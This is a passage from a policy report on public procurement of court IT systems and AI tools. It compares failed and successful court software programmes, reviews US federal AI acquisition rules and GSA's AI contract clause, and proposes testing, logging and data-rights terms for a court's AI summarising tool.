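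The recommendations are sensible but modest. GAO had reported years before that the Defense Department ran into trouble when it failed to secure data rights for weapons, so FEMA's mistake was not new. Officials who know about a problem may still not know what to write in the contract. Maven's managers held a two-day meeting with lawyers and contracting staff on data rights and still wanted more training. Officials also told GAO that they would like contract terms that an agency had already vetted, which would probably help them more than a collection of lessons.

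### Memorandum M-25-22

The government's main rules for buying AI are in OMB's *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025), known as M-25-22. OMB, the Office of Management and Budget, is the White House office that oversees federal spending and management. It issued the memorandum on 3 April 2025 to replace an earlier one from 2024. The duties vary in strength:

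| Subject | What agencies must do | What they decide for themselves |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Permanently bar suppliers from training commercial models on non-public inputs and outputs without consent; state who owns what | Who owns what |
| Lock-in | Include terms that keep the cost of switching down, where applicable | Which terms to use, such as moving data and models, handing over knowledge, or rights to code |
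| Testing | Test bids as far as practicable; secure the right to monitor the system regularly | How often to test and what counts as a pass |
| Model changes | Nothing specific | Whether a new version must meet a standard first, whether to demand a return to the old one, and whether to require notice of new features |
| End of contract | Nothing specific | When to stop using a system, and how to plan the transfer of data |

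The testing rules are the strongest part. An agency that runs an independent evaluation must use its own data, which should be hidden from the supplier and resemble real use as closely as possible. In Alaska, the developer had seen the test questions. Suppliers must also give agencies the access and time they need to finish an evaluation.

The rules are weakest on model changes. OMB encourages agencies to require that a new version meet performance standards before the supplier deploys it, but does not oblige them to.

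The memorandum applies to tenders issued from 30 September 2025 and to contract extensions after that date. The newest contract in GAO's sample dates from February 2025, so the failures above are not evidence that the rules do not work. However, the rules may not have prevented those failures. FEMA would have had to settle who owned its damage assessments, but it could have settled the question badly. The memorandum exempts common commercial products with substantial uses besides AI, such as word processors. That exemption might have covered the maintenance chatbot, depending on how far the supplier had tailored the software to GSA. The memorandum also exempts intelligence agencies and AI for national security systems, which probably excludes Maven.

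OMB gave each agency until 29 December 2025 to turn the memorandum into its own procedures, and two months less to set a standard process for data ownership. According to the White House's *AI Memo Fact Sheet* (2025), the new approach also removed "burdensome agency reporting requirements". Less reporting saves agencies work but makes it harder for outsiders to check compliance. GAO had earlier found that VA missed chances to save billions of dollars because it had not fully carried out an unrelated OMB purchasing policy.

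### The clause GSA wrote

In 2026 GSA wrote contract terms that agencies could use without drafting their own. The first version, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (GSA, 2026), covered contracts for AI capabilities in general. A revised draft in June covered only large language models, and GSA took comments on it until 3 August (GSA, *General Services Acquisition Regulation; Acquisition of Information and Communication Technology*, 2026). GSA issued the final clause at the end of September as a "class deviation", which works as policy until GSA withdraws it or completes formal rulemaking (Will, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, 2026). The clause took effect on 19 October, and contracting officers may add it to existing contracts.

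GSA's AI contract clause could make it easier for agencies to buy AI quickly without giving up protection. FEMA bought its planning tool through the Federal Supply Schedule, which left it little room to add AI terms. GSA planned to add the clause to Schedule contracts on 6 November, according to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, so agencies would get its protections without negotiating. The clause lets the government run its own automated tests on a system while staff use it. This would have only partly helped FEMA, which had wanted the supplier to do the testing.

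The narrowing to language models also limits which purchases the clause covers. According to the law firm Alston & Bird, the June draft counted everything the model generates under a contract as government data. FEMA lacked a term of this sort for its damage assessments, but the clause would not have covered them because they came from software that analyses images. GAO lists generative AI as the technology in only four of the 13 purchases.

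The clause goes further than M-25-22 on model changes. Before replacing a model, the supplier must use "reasonable efforts" to let the agency use the old and new versions side by side, for at least 30 days for a major change and 15 for a minor one. According to the consultancy Winvale, the early draft made these periods a firm condition of retiring the old model, so the final wording is weaker. If another company makes the model, the supplier need only pass on that company's notice within five business days and make its best efforts to provide the successor. This rule gives agencies the least protection when they buy through an intermediary, as Alaska's court did, although an intermediary cannot control when the model's maker retires it.

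Thirty days is enough for a simple test. By the estimates used for Alaska's chatbot, one reviewer could confirm an error rate below 1 per cent in about 50 hours. Confirming a rate below one in a thousand would take 500 hours. Three full-time reviewers could barely finish that in 30 days, with no time left to fix the errors they found, while six could finish in 15. An agency that has no test questions ready when the notice arrives will lose part of the period writing them. Testing tools can also be withdrawn. Zava notes that OpenAI planned to shut down its evaluation service on 30 November, the day Anthropic retired its model.

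The supplier must also report any material change that makes outputs less truthful, weakens safeguards or adds bias. It has seven days from identifying the change, so staff may rely on the answers before the agency learns of a problem. The deadline does not help if the supplier never looks for such changes.

Reactions to the final text were mostly cautious approval. *'Hallelujah'* (Will, 2026) quotes Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, calling it a significant improvement on the drafts. The contractors' association PSC (2026) had asked GSA in August to narrow the government's claims to data and intellectual property and to phase in the requirements. Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation objected to the government's right to test models for "unsolicited ideological content", because nobody knows what the phrase means. HMCTS had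 the same problem with its undefined limit on temporary processes. A vague criterion lets an official pass a system that should fail, or reject one for reasons that have little to do with its quality.

### Losing a supplier by government order

Agencies can also lose a supplier because their own government tells them to stop using it. Early in 2026 the Defense Department fell out with Anthropic because the department wanted to use the company's models for "all lawful purposes", and the administration ordered federal agencies to stop using them. The law firm Burr & Forman's *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh* describes GSA's first draft of the AI clause as following this "very public breakup". That draft would have barred a supplier's AI from refusing a request because of the supplier's own policies. By September, however, GSA was extending its $1 offer for Claude,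 and in October it agreed the new discount.

The final clause overrides a supplier's terms of service where the two conflict. This makes a mid-contract dispute less likely, but a supplier that cannot accept the clause may refuse to sign, leaving the agency without its models.

The clause offers less help when the government ends the arrangement. The 30-day overlap applies when the supplier replaces a model, whereas the government may suspend use at any time. Will reports that under the clause a supplier owes money towards decommissioning only if the agency has ended the contract for cause, and then no more than 25 per cent of the affected order. On a $1 million order, the agency could recover up to $250,000 if the supplier had broken the contract. If the supplier had done nothing wrong and the White House had ordered the agency to stop using the model, the agency would probably pay the whole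 cost.

That cost depends mostly on how the agency used the model. A platform like USAi, which already offers several companies' models, should make the change easier for staff who only need a general chatbot. A system built around one model needs new instructions and full retesting, and 30 days may be too short for that even if the supplier cooperates. The agency also has to know which products contain the forbidden model. Zava advises buyers to list every model that their contracts and integrations depend on. GSA would have had to list the chatbot in its maintenance software, even though it had never asked for one.

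## What the cases share and where they differ

The table compares the seven cases by how each buyer bought its system, what it knew before go-live and what leaving would involve.

| Case | Contract form | Who set the requirements | Evidence before go-live | Independent checking | How errors came to light | Cost of leaving |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, CCMS and its forerunners | One contract, fixed price per item, 102 amendments | Administrative Office, with some large courts | A year of tests by two courts on the civil system; CCMS never went live | One firm, part-time, with gaps | Live use, then staff tests | Well over $500 million spent by the time of the halt |
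| Netherlands, KEI | Built in-house on commercial products | Courts, under a law still in draft | Voluntary trials, long for asylum cases and short for commercial claims | Ten outside studies in two years | Outside review and a supplier's notice | An emergency act, and 25 months of separate rules at two courts |
| England and Wales, Common Platform | Built in-house with consultants | HMCTS and CPS, then HMCTS alone | One interim evaluation of one site | Government reviewers and auditors | HMCTS, after 15 months | £22.5 million written off for the shared design |
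| England and Wales, tribunal documents | Built by HMCTS with several suppliers | HMCTS, as a compromise between jurisdictions | Not reported | None before a whistleblower complained | Staff warnings, then a leak to the BBC | Not estimated; many services share the database |
| North Carolina, Odyssey | Ten-year contract for a packaged product | Court administration, after consulting users | Four early adopter counties | Not reported | Arrests, late releases and a lawsuit | About seven years at the first rollout's pace |
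| Alaska, AVA | Small contract, partly grant-funded | Court staff | More than a year of staff tests | None reported | Staff tests | Low, since the webpages and helpline remain |
| US agencies, 13 AI purchases | New contracts, orders under old ones, other agreements | Agencies, sometimes after a supplier's offer | Varied, with no agreed tests | GAO, afterwards | Mostly officials, during use | Not estimated; at least three tools retired |

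No form of contract kept a court programme out of trouble. California paid a fixed price for each item, the Dutch and English courts built their own software, and North Carolina bought a product that more than 1,000 counties already used. All four went on to the next court or release without first deciding what result would make them stop. Alaska did hold back its launch, but it had the smallest project and no old system about to fail.

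### Specification and the form of contract

More detailed requirements did not reliably produce better results. California's office did not know at the start what its courts wanted, while North Carolina wrote more than 300 pages of requirements after meetings around the state. Both bought software that disrupted their courts.

*Incentives versus Transaction Costs* (Bajari and Tadelis, 2001) compares fixed-price and cost-plus contracts using a model that draws on private construction. In the model, a complete design costs the buyer money, and the two sides have to renegotiate whatever the design leaves out. A fixed price gives the supplier a reason to save but makes each renegotiation a dispute over money. Under a cost-plus contract, the buyer repays the supplier's costs and adds a fee, so the supplier has less reason to save but changes are easier. Bajari and Tadelis conclude that cost-plus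 suits more complex projects.

California wanted a fixed price without a complete design, so it had to keep renegotiating. In 2006 and 2007 its office signed 66 amendments, about one every eleven days. Suppliers also include the expected cost of such changes in their bids. Bajari, Houghton and Tadelis, in *Bidding for Incomplete Contracts*, estimated from highway paving contracts that the costs of adapting the work made up about 10 per cent of the winning bid on average. The share may well be higher for court software, which is much harder to specify than a road surface.

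Evidence from actual contracts is less favourable to cost-based pricing. Brunjes (2016) found that US federal cost-reimbursement contracts were much more likely to end early than other types. But officials tend to choose these contracts for uncertain work, which is more likely to go wrong under any contract. Ending a contract early can also be a success, and 18F's method depends on the buyer being able to stop assigning work.

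The Dutch parliament gave nearly the opposite advice on pricing. The inquiry that led to the Bureau ICT-toetsing (BIT) recommended that ministries avoid hourly rates, or at least tie them to a specific result (Dutch House of Representatives, 2014). It also found that tenders specified too much, and wanted buyers to describe functions and leave technical details to the supplier. The disagreement over hourly rates is about whether the buyer can judge the work at the end of each cycle. If so, paying by the hour is safe, but the inquiry had concluded that Dutch officials generally could not judge it.

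### What the buyers knew

The inquiry ran from July 2012 to October 2014. A committee of five MPs commissioned two studies from a research firm, looked at several projects and held public hearings with 32 witnesses. It found that the government's knowledge of IT was "often far inferior" to its suppliers', and that officials frequently ignored suppliers' expertise anyway. Citing various experts, it estimated the waste at €1 billion to €5 billion a year. The range is wide because nobody had added up the government's IT spending since 1995. The committee looked for a common pattern among failures without comparing them with a matching set of successes, so its list of causes is less certain than its account of what happened.

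The committee's ten rules for new projects included standardising working methods before introducing advanced technology, making one person responsible for the budget and the contract, and ensuring that managers took criticism seriously, and KEI broke all three. The Dutch courts had the right advice in time, because the report appeared two months before the Council for the Judiciary more than tripled KEI's budget. But the BIT did not yet exist, and the Council agreed to join its reviews only after the reset. Computer Weekly's *Dutch government must sort IT mess as priority* reports that in 2019 the Dutch Court of Audit still blamed growing problems in IT management partly on a lack of experts in the ministries.

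Decarolis, Giuffrida and colleagues (2019), in *Bureaucratic Competence and Procurement Outcomes*, tried to measure how much a buyer's competence matters. They combined federal contract records for 2010 to 2015 with an annual staff survey covering 96 bureaus in 23 US agencies, and measured competence by how employees rated the quality of their own unit's work. Simply comparing agencies is misleading. NASA, one of the two most competent agencies on this measure, had worse delays and overruns than the two least competent because it buys more complicated things.

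To separate an office's competence from the complexity of its contracts, the study used the deaths of relatively young, well-paid managers and other office staff. Such a death disrupts a badly organised office more than a well-organised one, and is unrelated to how complicated the office's contracts are. On this basis, raising competence by one standard deviation, a sizeable but realistic step, cut delays by 23 per cent, cost overruns by 29 per cent and renegotiations by about half. The study estimates that bringing every bureau up to the level of the top tenth would save $2.6 billion a year in overruns.

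The study covers services and construction in general, not just software. A manager's death might also delay a contract even in a competent office, which would exaggerate the estimate. Still, the effect is large enough to matter even if only half of it is real. The study also found signs that cooperation within an office was the main driver. That fits KEI, where nobody could settle disputes between the courts and the IT organisation.

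### Testing and the use of pilots

The number of early adopter sites seems to have mattered little. The Dutch programme had two, North Carolina four and the Common Platform 19. In North Carolina, the late releases from Mecklenburg's jail began eight months after the four pilot counties went live, and after the state had postponed Mecklenburg's launch several times to repair defects. *Connecting Tennessee's Courts* (2026), a ThinkTennessee policy paper for a state about to replace 14 systems with one, is therefore too generous in citing North Carolina as evidence that pilots limit the damage by letting the state fix faults before going further.

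Agile development is also supposed to reveal problems early, but it did not protect the Common Platform, whose managers fixed the dates and budgets in advance. Research on the method is divided. *Taxing the Taxpayers*, by Dwai Roy and co-authors, examined how often 240 federal technology programmes at 24 agencies revised their baselines, the official plans for budget, schedule and scope. The programmes contained about 800 projects and 4,000 smaller units of work. Those with more projects revised their baselines more often, but the link was weaker where managers were more competent or had divided the work into smaller units. Roy told Federal News Network that programmes using agile methods also had more revisions, and blamed too little planning at the start.

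Lisa Schlosser, then acting federal chief information officer, told Federal News Network the opposite, that agencies using agile or similar methods had better cost and schedule results. Both findings drew on the government's public IT dashboard. Both can be true, because a team that learns as it goes will revise its plan more often and may still spend less. Neither shows whether agile methods cause the difference, because agencies choose which projects to run that way.

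### Accountability for errors

In the court programmes, the people who knew about a fault often had no power to stop the work. The Dutch inquiry heard that the people building a system usually understood its problems but told decision-makers what they thought they wanted to hear. When the Social Insurance Bank cancelled a project in September 2014 after eight years, the government's IT dashboard still showed it as green. California's managers withheld critical reports from the oversight committees. HMCTS lowered its risk rating for the hidden documents after checking a few months of cases.

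Economists would look for the cause in who pays for poor quality. Hart, Shleifer and Vishny (1997), in *The Proper Scope of Government*, modelled the choice between providing a service in-house and contracting it out when no contract can fully describe quality. The person running the service can put effort e into cutting costs and effort i into improving quality. Cost cuts save c(e) but reduce quality by b(e), and improvements are worth β(i) after their own cost. Society does best when the provider maximises

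c(e) − b(e) + β(i) − e − i

A private contractor controls the facility, so it keeps the whole saving and ignores the loss of quality. It has to negotiate payment for any improvement, and the model assumes that the two sides split that gain equally. The contractor therefore maximises

c(e) + ½β(i) − e − i

Suppose a supplier can spend $60,000 of effort to find a saving of $100,000 that does $70,000 of harm to the court. The supplier gains $40,000, so it goes ahead, even though society loses $30,000. A government employee needs approval for the change and would receive at most half of the $30,000 left after the harm, which is not worth $60,000 of effort. The same weak incentive makes employees slower to find harmless savings.

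A supplier like Tyler, which owns its software and warrants only what its documents describe, resembles the contractor in the model. More testing of the link to the jails would have cost Tyler money, and most of the benefit would have gone to people who were not party to the contract. About a third of KEI's overrun came from lower productivity than planned, which fits the other half of the model, although KEI's in-house developers were also new to the work.

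The case for building in-house, however, assumes that officials act for the public. Hart and colleagues relax this assumption to consider corruption and patronage, whereas the problem at HMCTS was that managers judged their own mistake and decided whom to tell. Moving the work in-house removes the supplier's reason to cut corners, but the agency still has reasons to keep quiet about its mistakes.

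Independent reviewers can help with that, though doing so can put their own positions at risk. The BIT sent its reports directly to the Dutch parliament, and critical ones repeatedly led ministers to suspend projects. Computer Weekly reported that the BIT's head stepped down in 2019 after a conflict with senior officials at the interior ministry.

### Dependence on suppliers

California depended on the developer that had written its system, and depended on it more with each amendment. The Odyssey buyers depended on their supplier from the moment they signed, because it owned both the product and the courts' additions to it. Building in-house only changed whom the buyer depended on. KEI's developers relied on products that the companies behind them could retire, and HMCTS relied on consultants whose advice its own staff struggled to judge.

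The usual remedy is modular contracting, in which the buyer splits a system into small contracts and invites bids for each. 18F argued in *Why we love modular contracting* (2019) that frequent tenders keep other companies informed about the system, so they can compete for the next piece. It also admitted that very small contracts can put bidders off. Dividing the work does not help much without that competition. California's contract grew in 102 steps, all with the same company.

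Splitting a system also creates more interfaces. The Common Platform lost notifications at its interfaces, and North Carolina lost track of cancelled warrants at its own. A court that buys in modules therefore needs staff competent to test the links between them.

According to the inquiry, few of the Dutch government's IT contracts had clauses setting out when the buyer could end the project early and what would happen then. Officials tended to put signed contracts away and forget them, and they settled disputes in private, often with little concern for the sums involved.

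### How unusual the failures are

Auditors look for troubled projects, so the cases above cannot show how often court technology projects fail. *The Empirical Reality of IT Project Cost Overruns* (Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues, 2022) covers 5,392 projects that ended between 2002 and 2014. About half came from US federal agencies through freedom of information requests, and the rest from companies. For the 4,677 with both an estimate and a final cost, the median project cost what its managers had estimated. The mean cost was 1.8 times the estimate because a few projects overran enormously, including one estimated at $1,500 that cost $425,000.

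The researchers found that the large overruns follow a power law, a distribution in which extreme values are far more common than on a bell curve. Some 495 projects, about 11 per cent, cost more than twice the estimate. Among those, the fitted curve gives the chance of exceeding x times the estimate as

P = (x/2)^(−1.3)

A project that has already doubled in cost has about a 41 per cent chance of passing four times its estimate and a 12 per cent chance of passing ten times. California's forecast rose from $260 million to $1.9 billion, 7.3 times the original figure. On this curve, about one project in fifty has an increase that large. KEI's IT spending was about 1.3 times its 2014 budget, but that budget was more than three times the first one, so the size of the overrun depends on which budget is used as the baseline.

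Public projects had a higher mean overrun than private ones, 2.1 times the estimate against 1.4, but they were also larger, and the shape of the extreme overruns did not differ significantly between the two groups. Flyvbjerg and colleagues suggest that extreme overruns arise because the parts of an IT system depend closely on each other. Their computer simulation showed that a problem in one part can spread and produce this pattern of overruns. This makes the explanation plausible but does not show that this happened in the projects they studied.

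This sample is probably biased towards better projects, the opposite of the audits' bias. It leaves out cancelled projects, so neither CCMS nor KEI's abandoned releases could have appeared in it. Only 29 of the 367 companies approached agreed to share data, and companies with good records that they are willing to share may also run better projects. The typical IT project is therefore probably somewhat worse than the median suggests and much better than the court cases.

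Courts do finish these systems. ThinkTennessee counts 25 American states that already run their courts on unified software and another 15 that are building it. The 25 are counted because their systems are in use, regardless of any problems those systems caused along the way.

### Oregon and Wisconsin

Oregon is the best available comparison for North Carolina, because it bought the same product. Its legislature approved a business case in 2008. The courts first planned to buy the best separate product for each function, but they switched to a single package in 2010 and later chose Odyssey after competitive bidding. They had spent about $26 million by the end of the 2009–11 budget period, before any trial court had the new system. The rest of the programme went much better. The Oregon Judicial Department reported in *Oregon eCourt* (2016) that the last trial courts went live in June 2016,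 on schedule, and that the programme cost $91 million, within budget.

Oregon's legislators agreed a list of 37 tasks with the chief justice and asked for a separate plan for each of the first five courts, with measures of success written in advance, a review after go-live and a list of lessons for the next court. *OJD* (Cummings, 2013), a memo from the legislature's IT analyst to a budget subcommittee, found that all five went live on schedule and that each launch went more smoothly than the one before. The courts began in Yamhill County in June 2012 and were to review all five launches before moving to Multnomah County, which includes Portland and handled 35 per cent of the state's filings. They had hoped to reach Multnomah within a year, according to the Oregon State Bar, but took almost two. North Carolina, by contrast, put Wake County, which includes Raleigh, in its first group.

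Oregon also customised the software only where the law required it, and hired an outside firm to report on quality every quarter. It gave more than 180,000 hours of training, an average of more than 100 hours per person if only the 1,700 or so judges and staff it counted received it.

Oregon therefore avoided several of the faults in the other programmes, but not lock-in, because Tyler supplied the software for case management, finance, juries and electronic filing. Dependence on one supplier evidently does not make a rollout fail, but it puts the court at a disadvantage when the contract ends and it has to negotiate.

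The evidence for Oregon's success is thinner than the evidence for failure elsewhere. The cost and schedule figures are the department's own. Cummings did not work for the courts but had helped to schedule their work, and wrote before the largest court went live. The only problem the memo records is that companies that bought court data had trouble getting it after the first conversions. Neither account gives a count of late releases or mistaken arrests, the harms that mattered most in North Carolina.

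Wisconsin, by contrast, wrote its own software. Its court programme, CCAP, began in 1987. According to a description on the Wisconsin Legislature's site, it succeeded because it involved users in design. Jean Bousquet, the courts' chief information officer, testified that CCAP staff write the software to fit the state's laws and provide training and a helpline. Bousquet told the Wisconsin Court System that electronic filing had spread through the counties faster than expected.

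All of this is the programme's own account, but the system has lasted for decades, which is at least some evidence of competence. North Carolina's courts also used to develop software through their own technology division, with worse results. Evaluators reporting to the state's General Assembly found that the division set priorities from the top and did not consult users early enough. An earlier warrant database, due statewide in July 2004, reached only a one-county pilot in June 2008.

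### Divided authority as a rival explanation

Perhaps courts fail at these projects mainly because nobody is in charge, rather than because of procurement. Two of the cases provide good evidence for this. California's Judicial Council could legally compel the trial courts to use CCMS, but the California State Auditor concluded that the system would succeed only with their support. In the Netherlands, self-governing courts kept adding requests that no one could refuse.

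But some of the resistance was a reaction to the software. Bruiniers, speaking for the California project, told the California Bar Journal that Los Angeles had not ruled out CCMS but wanted assurance that it would work. Better evidence from testing might have persuaded Los Angeles to adopt it.

Divided authority explains other cases less well. HMCTS had sole control of the Common Platform from 2021, yet the system still failed to send notifications for more than a year. Wisconsin's trial courts are organised by county, and in the early 1990s the state offered them its software instead of ordering them to use it. Federal agencies have clearer chains of command than courts, but Roy cited a GAO finding that more than half of federal technology programmes had revised their baseline at least once, and more than a quarter at least twice. Divided authority also occurs outside the courts. The Dutch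 inquiry found that four ministries shared responsibility for IT policy and that the government chief information officer relied mainly on persuasion.

Divided authority explains why so few Californian courts wanted CCMS and why KEI kept growing. But a single office could, without any judge's agreement, have started a warranty at go-live, set a numerical cap on "limited" temporary processes or required the software to report failed emails.

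## Which lessons carry over to AI contracts

Suppose a court that handles 20,000 case files a year wants a tool to summarise them. Judges would read each summary before deciding which documents to open. The Ministry of Justice's *AI action plan for justice* (2025) names summarising bundles as a possible use of AI by judges in England and Wales. The court signs a five-year contract with a small supplier whose product runs on another company's language model. The working times below are assumptions, chosen to show the scale of the task.

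Several terms that would have helped the court programmes would help in AI contracts unchanged. The acceptance test would need changing, because the tool's underlying model will probably change several times in five years. The usual advice on vendor lock-in may also need revising, because AI agents can now rewrite large programs in days.

### Terms a court can reuse

The lesson on data rights is the simplest to carry over. FEMA could not share its own damage assessments because it had not secured the rights before signing the contract. A court needs to own the summaries, its staff's corrections to them and the records of how the tool was working when it wrote them. It also needs a copy of the prompts, the written instructions that steer the model. According to *Prompts for Public-Sector LLMs Should Be Governed as Commons* (2026), often the provider controls the model and the supplier controls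 the prompts, while the public body gets the outputs without an audit trail. The prompts may contain months of work on what a summary should include, and a new supplier could start from them.

The European Commission's *Model contractual clauses for the public procurement of High-Risk AI* (2025), optional text that public buyers can attach to a contract, covers data well. The buyer owns the data it provides and any data that the parties collect under the contract, including labelled versions. The supplier may use this data only to perform the contract, unless an annex allows more. It must hand the data over on request, in a format the buyer chooses.

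The warranty should cover live use. California's warranty on its civil system ran out before any court had gone live. The EU clauses avoid this by requiring the supplier to keep the system compliant from delivery until the contract ends. This requirement suits a hosted service better than a 12-month warranty, because any update can introduce a fault.

Independent checking also carries over, because AI suppliers often give the court little evidence of how well their products perform. In *Disclosure or Marketing?*, Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues (2026) studied 39 completed copies of a fact sheet that a coalition of American governments asks AI suppliers to fill in. Its 23 questions cover matters such as training data and performance. In 21 of the 39, the supplier reported no performance results, and 18 of those named a measure without giving a number. Others made claims such as 90 per cent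 accuracy "based on internal testing" without describing the test. None used a public dataset.

The researchers also interviewed nine people from suppliers and ten public officials. Officials wanted to use the fact sheet to assess risk, while suppliers often treated it as marketing and worried about legal exposure and about competitors reading it. These suppliers had chosen to join the coalition or sell to its members, so suppliers that did neither may disclose even less. Kuehnert and colleagues still think the fact sheet is useful for starting a conversation, which seems right. The court could ask what a supplier's 90 per cent refers to, but it should not accept the tool on the basis of the answer.

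### Secret scores and *State v. Loomis*

A supplier may refuse to explain how its product works. The Wisconsin Supreme Court considered the consequences in *State v. Loomis* (2016). The judge in Eric Loomis's case had seen a score from COMPAS, a tool that estimates a defendant's risk of reoffending. Its developer, Northpointe, treated how the tool weighted factors as a trade secret. Loomis argued that a defendant could not check a score's accuracy without knowing how the tool calculated it.

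The court allowed judges to consider the score, within limits. It reasoned that Loomis had the same report as the judge, could check the 21 listed questions and answers about past arrests and similar matters, and could argue that the score was wrong. According to the Wisconsin State Public Defender's *SCOW upholds use of COMPAS at sentencing* (2016), a judge must give reasons that support the sentence independently of the score, and any report with a score must carry a written warning about the tool's limits.

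More important for a buyer, Wisconsin had not yet finished a study of how well COMPAS worked on the state's own population. New York had found the tool satisfactory, but a California study had found no sound evidence that it predicted reoffending among that state's offenders. Trade secrecy did not prevent a local study, which needs only the scores and a record of who reoffended. Judges also later used the tool in sentencing, although Wisconsin's corrections department had chosen it in 2012 for its own officers.

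The safeguards in *Loomis* would protect people less well against a bad summary. A defendant can check 21 answers in a few minutes but can't spot an omission in a summary they have never seen. The contract should therefore let the court give both sides the summary and a list of the documents behind it. The EU clauses include an optional right to disclose this kind of information to people affected by a decision. An error rate measured on the court's own files would also show a judge how often the tool goes wrong, which a general warning does not.

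### A limit for each kind of error

A supplier might offer the court a summarising tool that is "99 per cent accurate". Judges would then get 200 faulty summaries a year. These might only misspell a name, which hardly anyone would mind, or they might omit a key document. The requirement should therefore set a separate limit for each type of error.

| Error | Limit | Files a year at the limit | Errors allowed in a test of 1,000 files |
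|---|---|---|---|
| Summary omits a key document | 1% | 200 | 4 |
| Summary gets a date, a party or a ruling wrong | 1% | 200 | 4 |
| Summary states something the file does not support | 0.5% | 100 | 1 |
| Tool leaves a document off its list of the file's contents | None | 0 | 0 |

The last column allows for chance at 95 per cent confidence. A tool that only just met these limits would produce 500 faulty summaries a year if each mistake fell in a different file. A single accuracy target of 97.5 per cent would permit the same number, but all 500 could then be omissions.

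Ordinary software can enforce the rule in the last row without AI. It can compare the case record with the list at the top of each summary and block the summary if a document is missing or the tool could not read it. The court can check this rule like any other software, and it would catch the kind of fault that hid evidence in the English tribunal. The statistical limits then apply only to what the model writes.

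The court has to define a "key document" before the tender, perhaps as one that a judge who had read the whole file would want to see before deciding. To test the definition, two lawyers could label the same 100 files separately. If they disagree about five, a limit of 1 per cent is more precise than the court's own judgement, and a supplier that fails will dispute the marking. HMCTS left its limit on temporary processes undefined, so any result could pass.

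The court may want a stricter limit than 1 per cent for omissions. Under the formula used for Alaska's chatbot, it would need about 3,000 files with no omissions to show that the rate was below one in a thousand. The court should also test its own staff. If clerks miss a key document in 3 per cent of the files they summarise by hand, a tool that just met the 1 per cent limit would cut the number of files with a missed document from 600 a year to 200.

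*Human-AI Interaction Requirements in Public Sector Procurements* (Abbasi, Mikkonen and colleagues, 2026) proposes a similar method for requirements about how people use AI. The buyer turns a principle such as transparency into a specific requirement, then into a contract clause, and checks it by having representative users work through realistic scenarios. For the summarising tool, the clause might require that a judge can find the source of any sentence within a few seconds. The method is based on a literature review, and the researchers have not yet tried it on a real purchase.

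### Testing again after every model change

The court should own the test. It could have lawyers list the key documents in 1,000 closed files, which would take 500 hours at half an hour a file. The supplier has to receive the files for its service to process them, but it doesn't need the lawyers' lists. The contract should forbid the supplier to keep the files or train on them, and the court could replace 200 files after each test in case some leak.

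The mix of files matters too. If only 100 of the 1,000 contain handwritten evidence, even a perfect score on those shows only that the error rate for such files is below about 3 per cent. People without lawyers probably submit more handwritten evidence than others, so the court should include extra files with such evidence and report their results separately.

Anthropic retired one model in November 2026 after about 14 months. At that rate, the court would face four model changes in five years. With the lists ready, marking the new summaries might take five minutes each, or 83 hours in total. One person could finish within the 30 days of overlap that GSA's clause asks suppliers to try to provide. If the court also had to write the lists, the job would take about 15 weeks.

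The contract could then say:

- Any change to the model, the prompts or the way the tool searches a file triggers a re-test.
- The supplier gives 60 days' notice, or passes on the model maker's notice the day it arrives.
- The old version stays in use until the new one passes.
- If the model maker withdraws the old version first, the court may suspend the tool and stop paying for it.

The fourth term matters most for a small supplier, which cannot make another company keep an old model running. Staff would go back to reading files unaided until a version passed.

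The EU clauses are weaker on this point. They require a new assessment after a "substantial modification", defined as a change that the first assessment did not plan for and that affects compliance or the system's purpose. A supplier could therefore avoid reassessing future model updates by listing them in its first assessment. Nobody knows whether an update affects compliance until someone tests it. The supplier also carries out the assessment itself, although the buyer may order an audit once a year or after a substantial modification, and may use an independent auditor.

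*The urban right to AI* (2026), on AI in public spaces, recommends that contracts plan for updates and drift and name the conditions that would end a system's use. Drift needs its own check, because performance can fall without any announced change. CSIS's *Redesigning UK Defense Procurement for the AI Era* warns that a system that tested well can fail six months into use. A lawyer at the court could check 20 random summaries a month in about ten hours. If the share of summaries with omissions rose to 5 per cent, this check would have a 64 per cent chance of including at least one of them within a month and a 95 per cent chance within three months.

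### Records for a look-back review

Suppose the court learns in June that the tool has been ignoring handwritten letters since a model change on 1 March, and that it has summarised about 5,000 files since then. If the log records the model version and the type of each document, the court can pick out the files with handwriting, perhaps 300, and a lawyer can reread them in 150 hours. Without the log, the lawyer would have to reread all 5,000, which would take 2,500 hours, and the court might not know that the fault began in March.

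The log should keep the summary exactly as the judge saw it, the documents the tool received, the prompts and the model version. Abbasi and colleagues also include the final human decision. The EU clauses oblige the supplier to keep the logs throughout the contract and hand them over at the end. The court should also take the optional clause that gives the buyer access in real time. HMCTS could trace every failed notification on the Common Platform because it ran the system itself, but a court that depends on the supplier for its logs may have to ask the company at fault for the evidence. The court should keep the logs for as long as the parties can appeal, which may be longer than the contract.

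### How cities buy AI in practice

These terms protect a buyer only if there is a contract to put them in. Johnson, Silva and colleagues (2024) interviewed 19 employees of seven American cities for *Legacy Procurement Practices Shape How U.S. Cities Govern AI* and found that the cities acquired most of their AI without a formal tender. Staff bought cheap subscriptions on a purchasing card, used free tools, accepted donations or joined another government's contract. In such cases the city usually accepted the supplier's terms unchanged. A court clerk could likewise start summarising files with a free chatbot without any tender.

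When the cities did negotiate, they often got little. Suppliers refused to break down accuracy by demographic group or to say whether they would train models on city data. One city bought a chatbot without anyone raising the risk of hallucinations. Some employees did not know what to do with suppliers' answers, such as a performance score with no indication of what would be good enough. Several cities struggled to switch off AI features that suppliers had added to software they already depended on. GSA similarly received a chatbot it had not requested.

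The sample leans towards large cities, and the researchers did not interview suppliers. But alongside the complaints, some employees described helpful suppliers. One supplier was open about its drones' limits, so a city kept them out of places where they worked badly.

Three of the cities had set up an AI review that staff must request before acquiring a tool. The review is separate from the purchasing process, so it can cover free tools as well as expensive ones. A court could adopt the same rule and apply it to new AI features in software it already has, including its case management system.

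### European and British guidance

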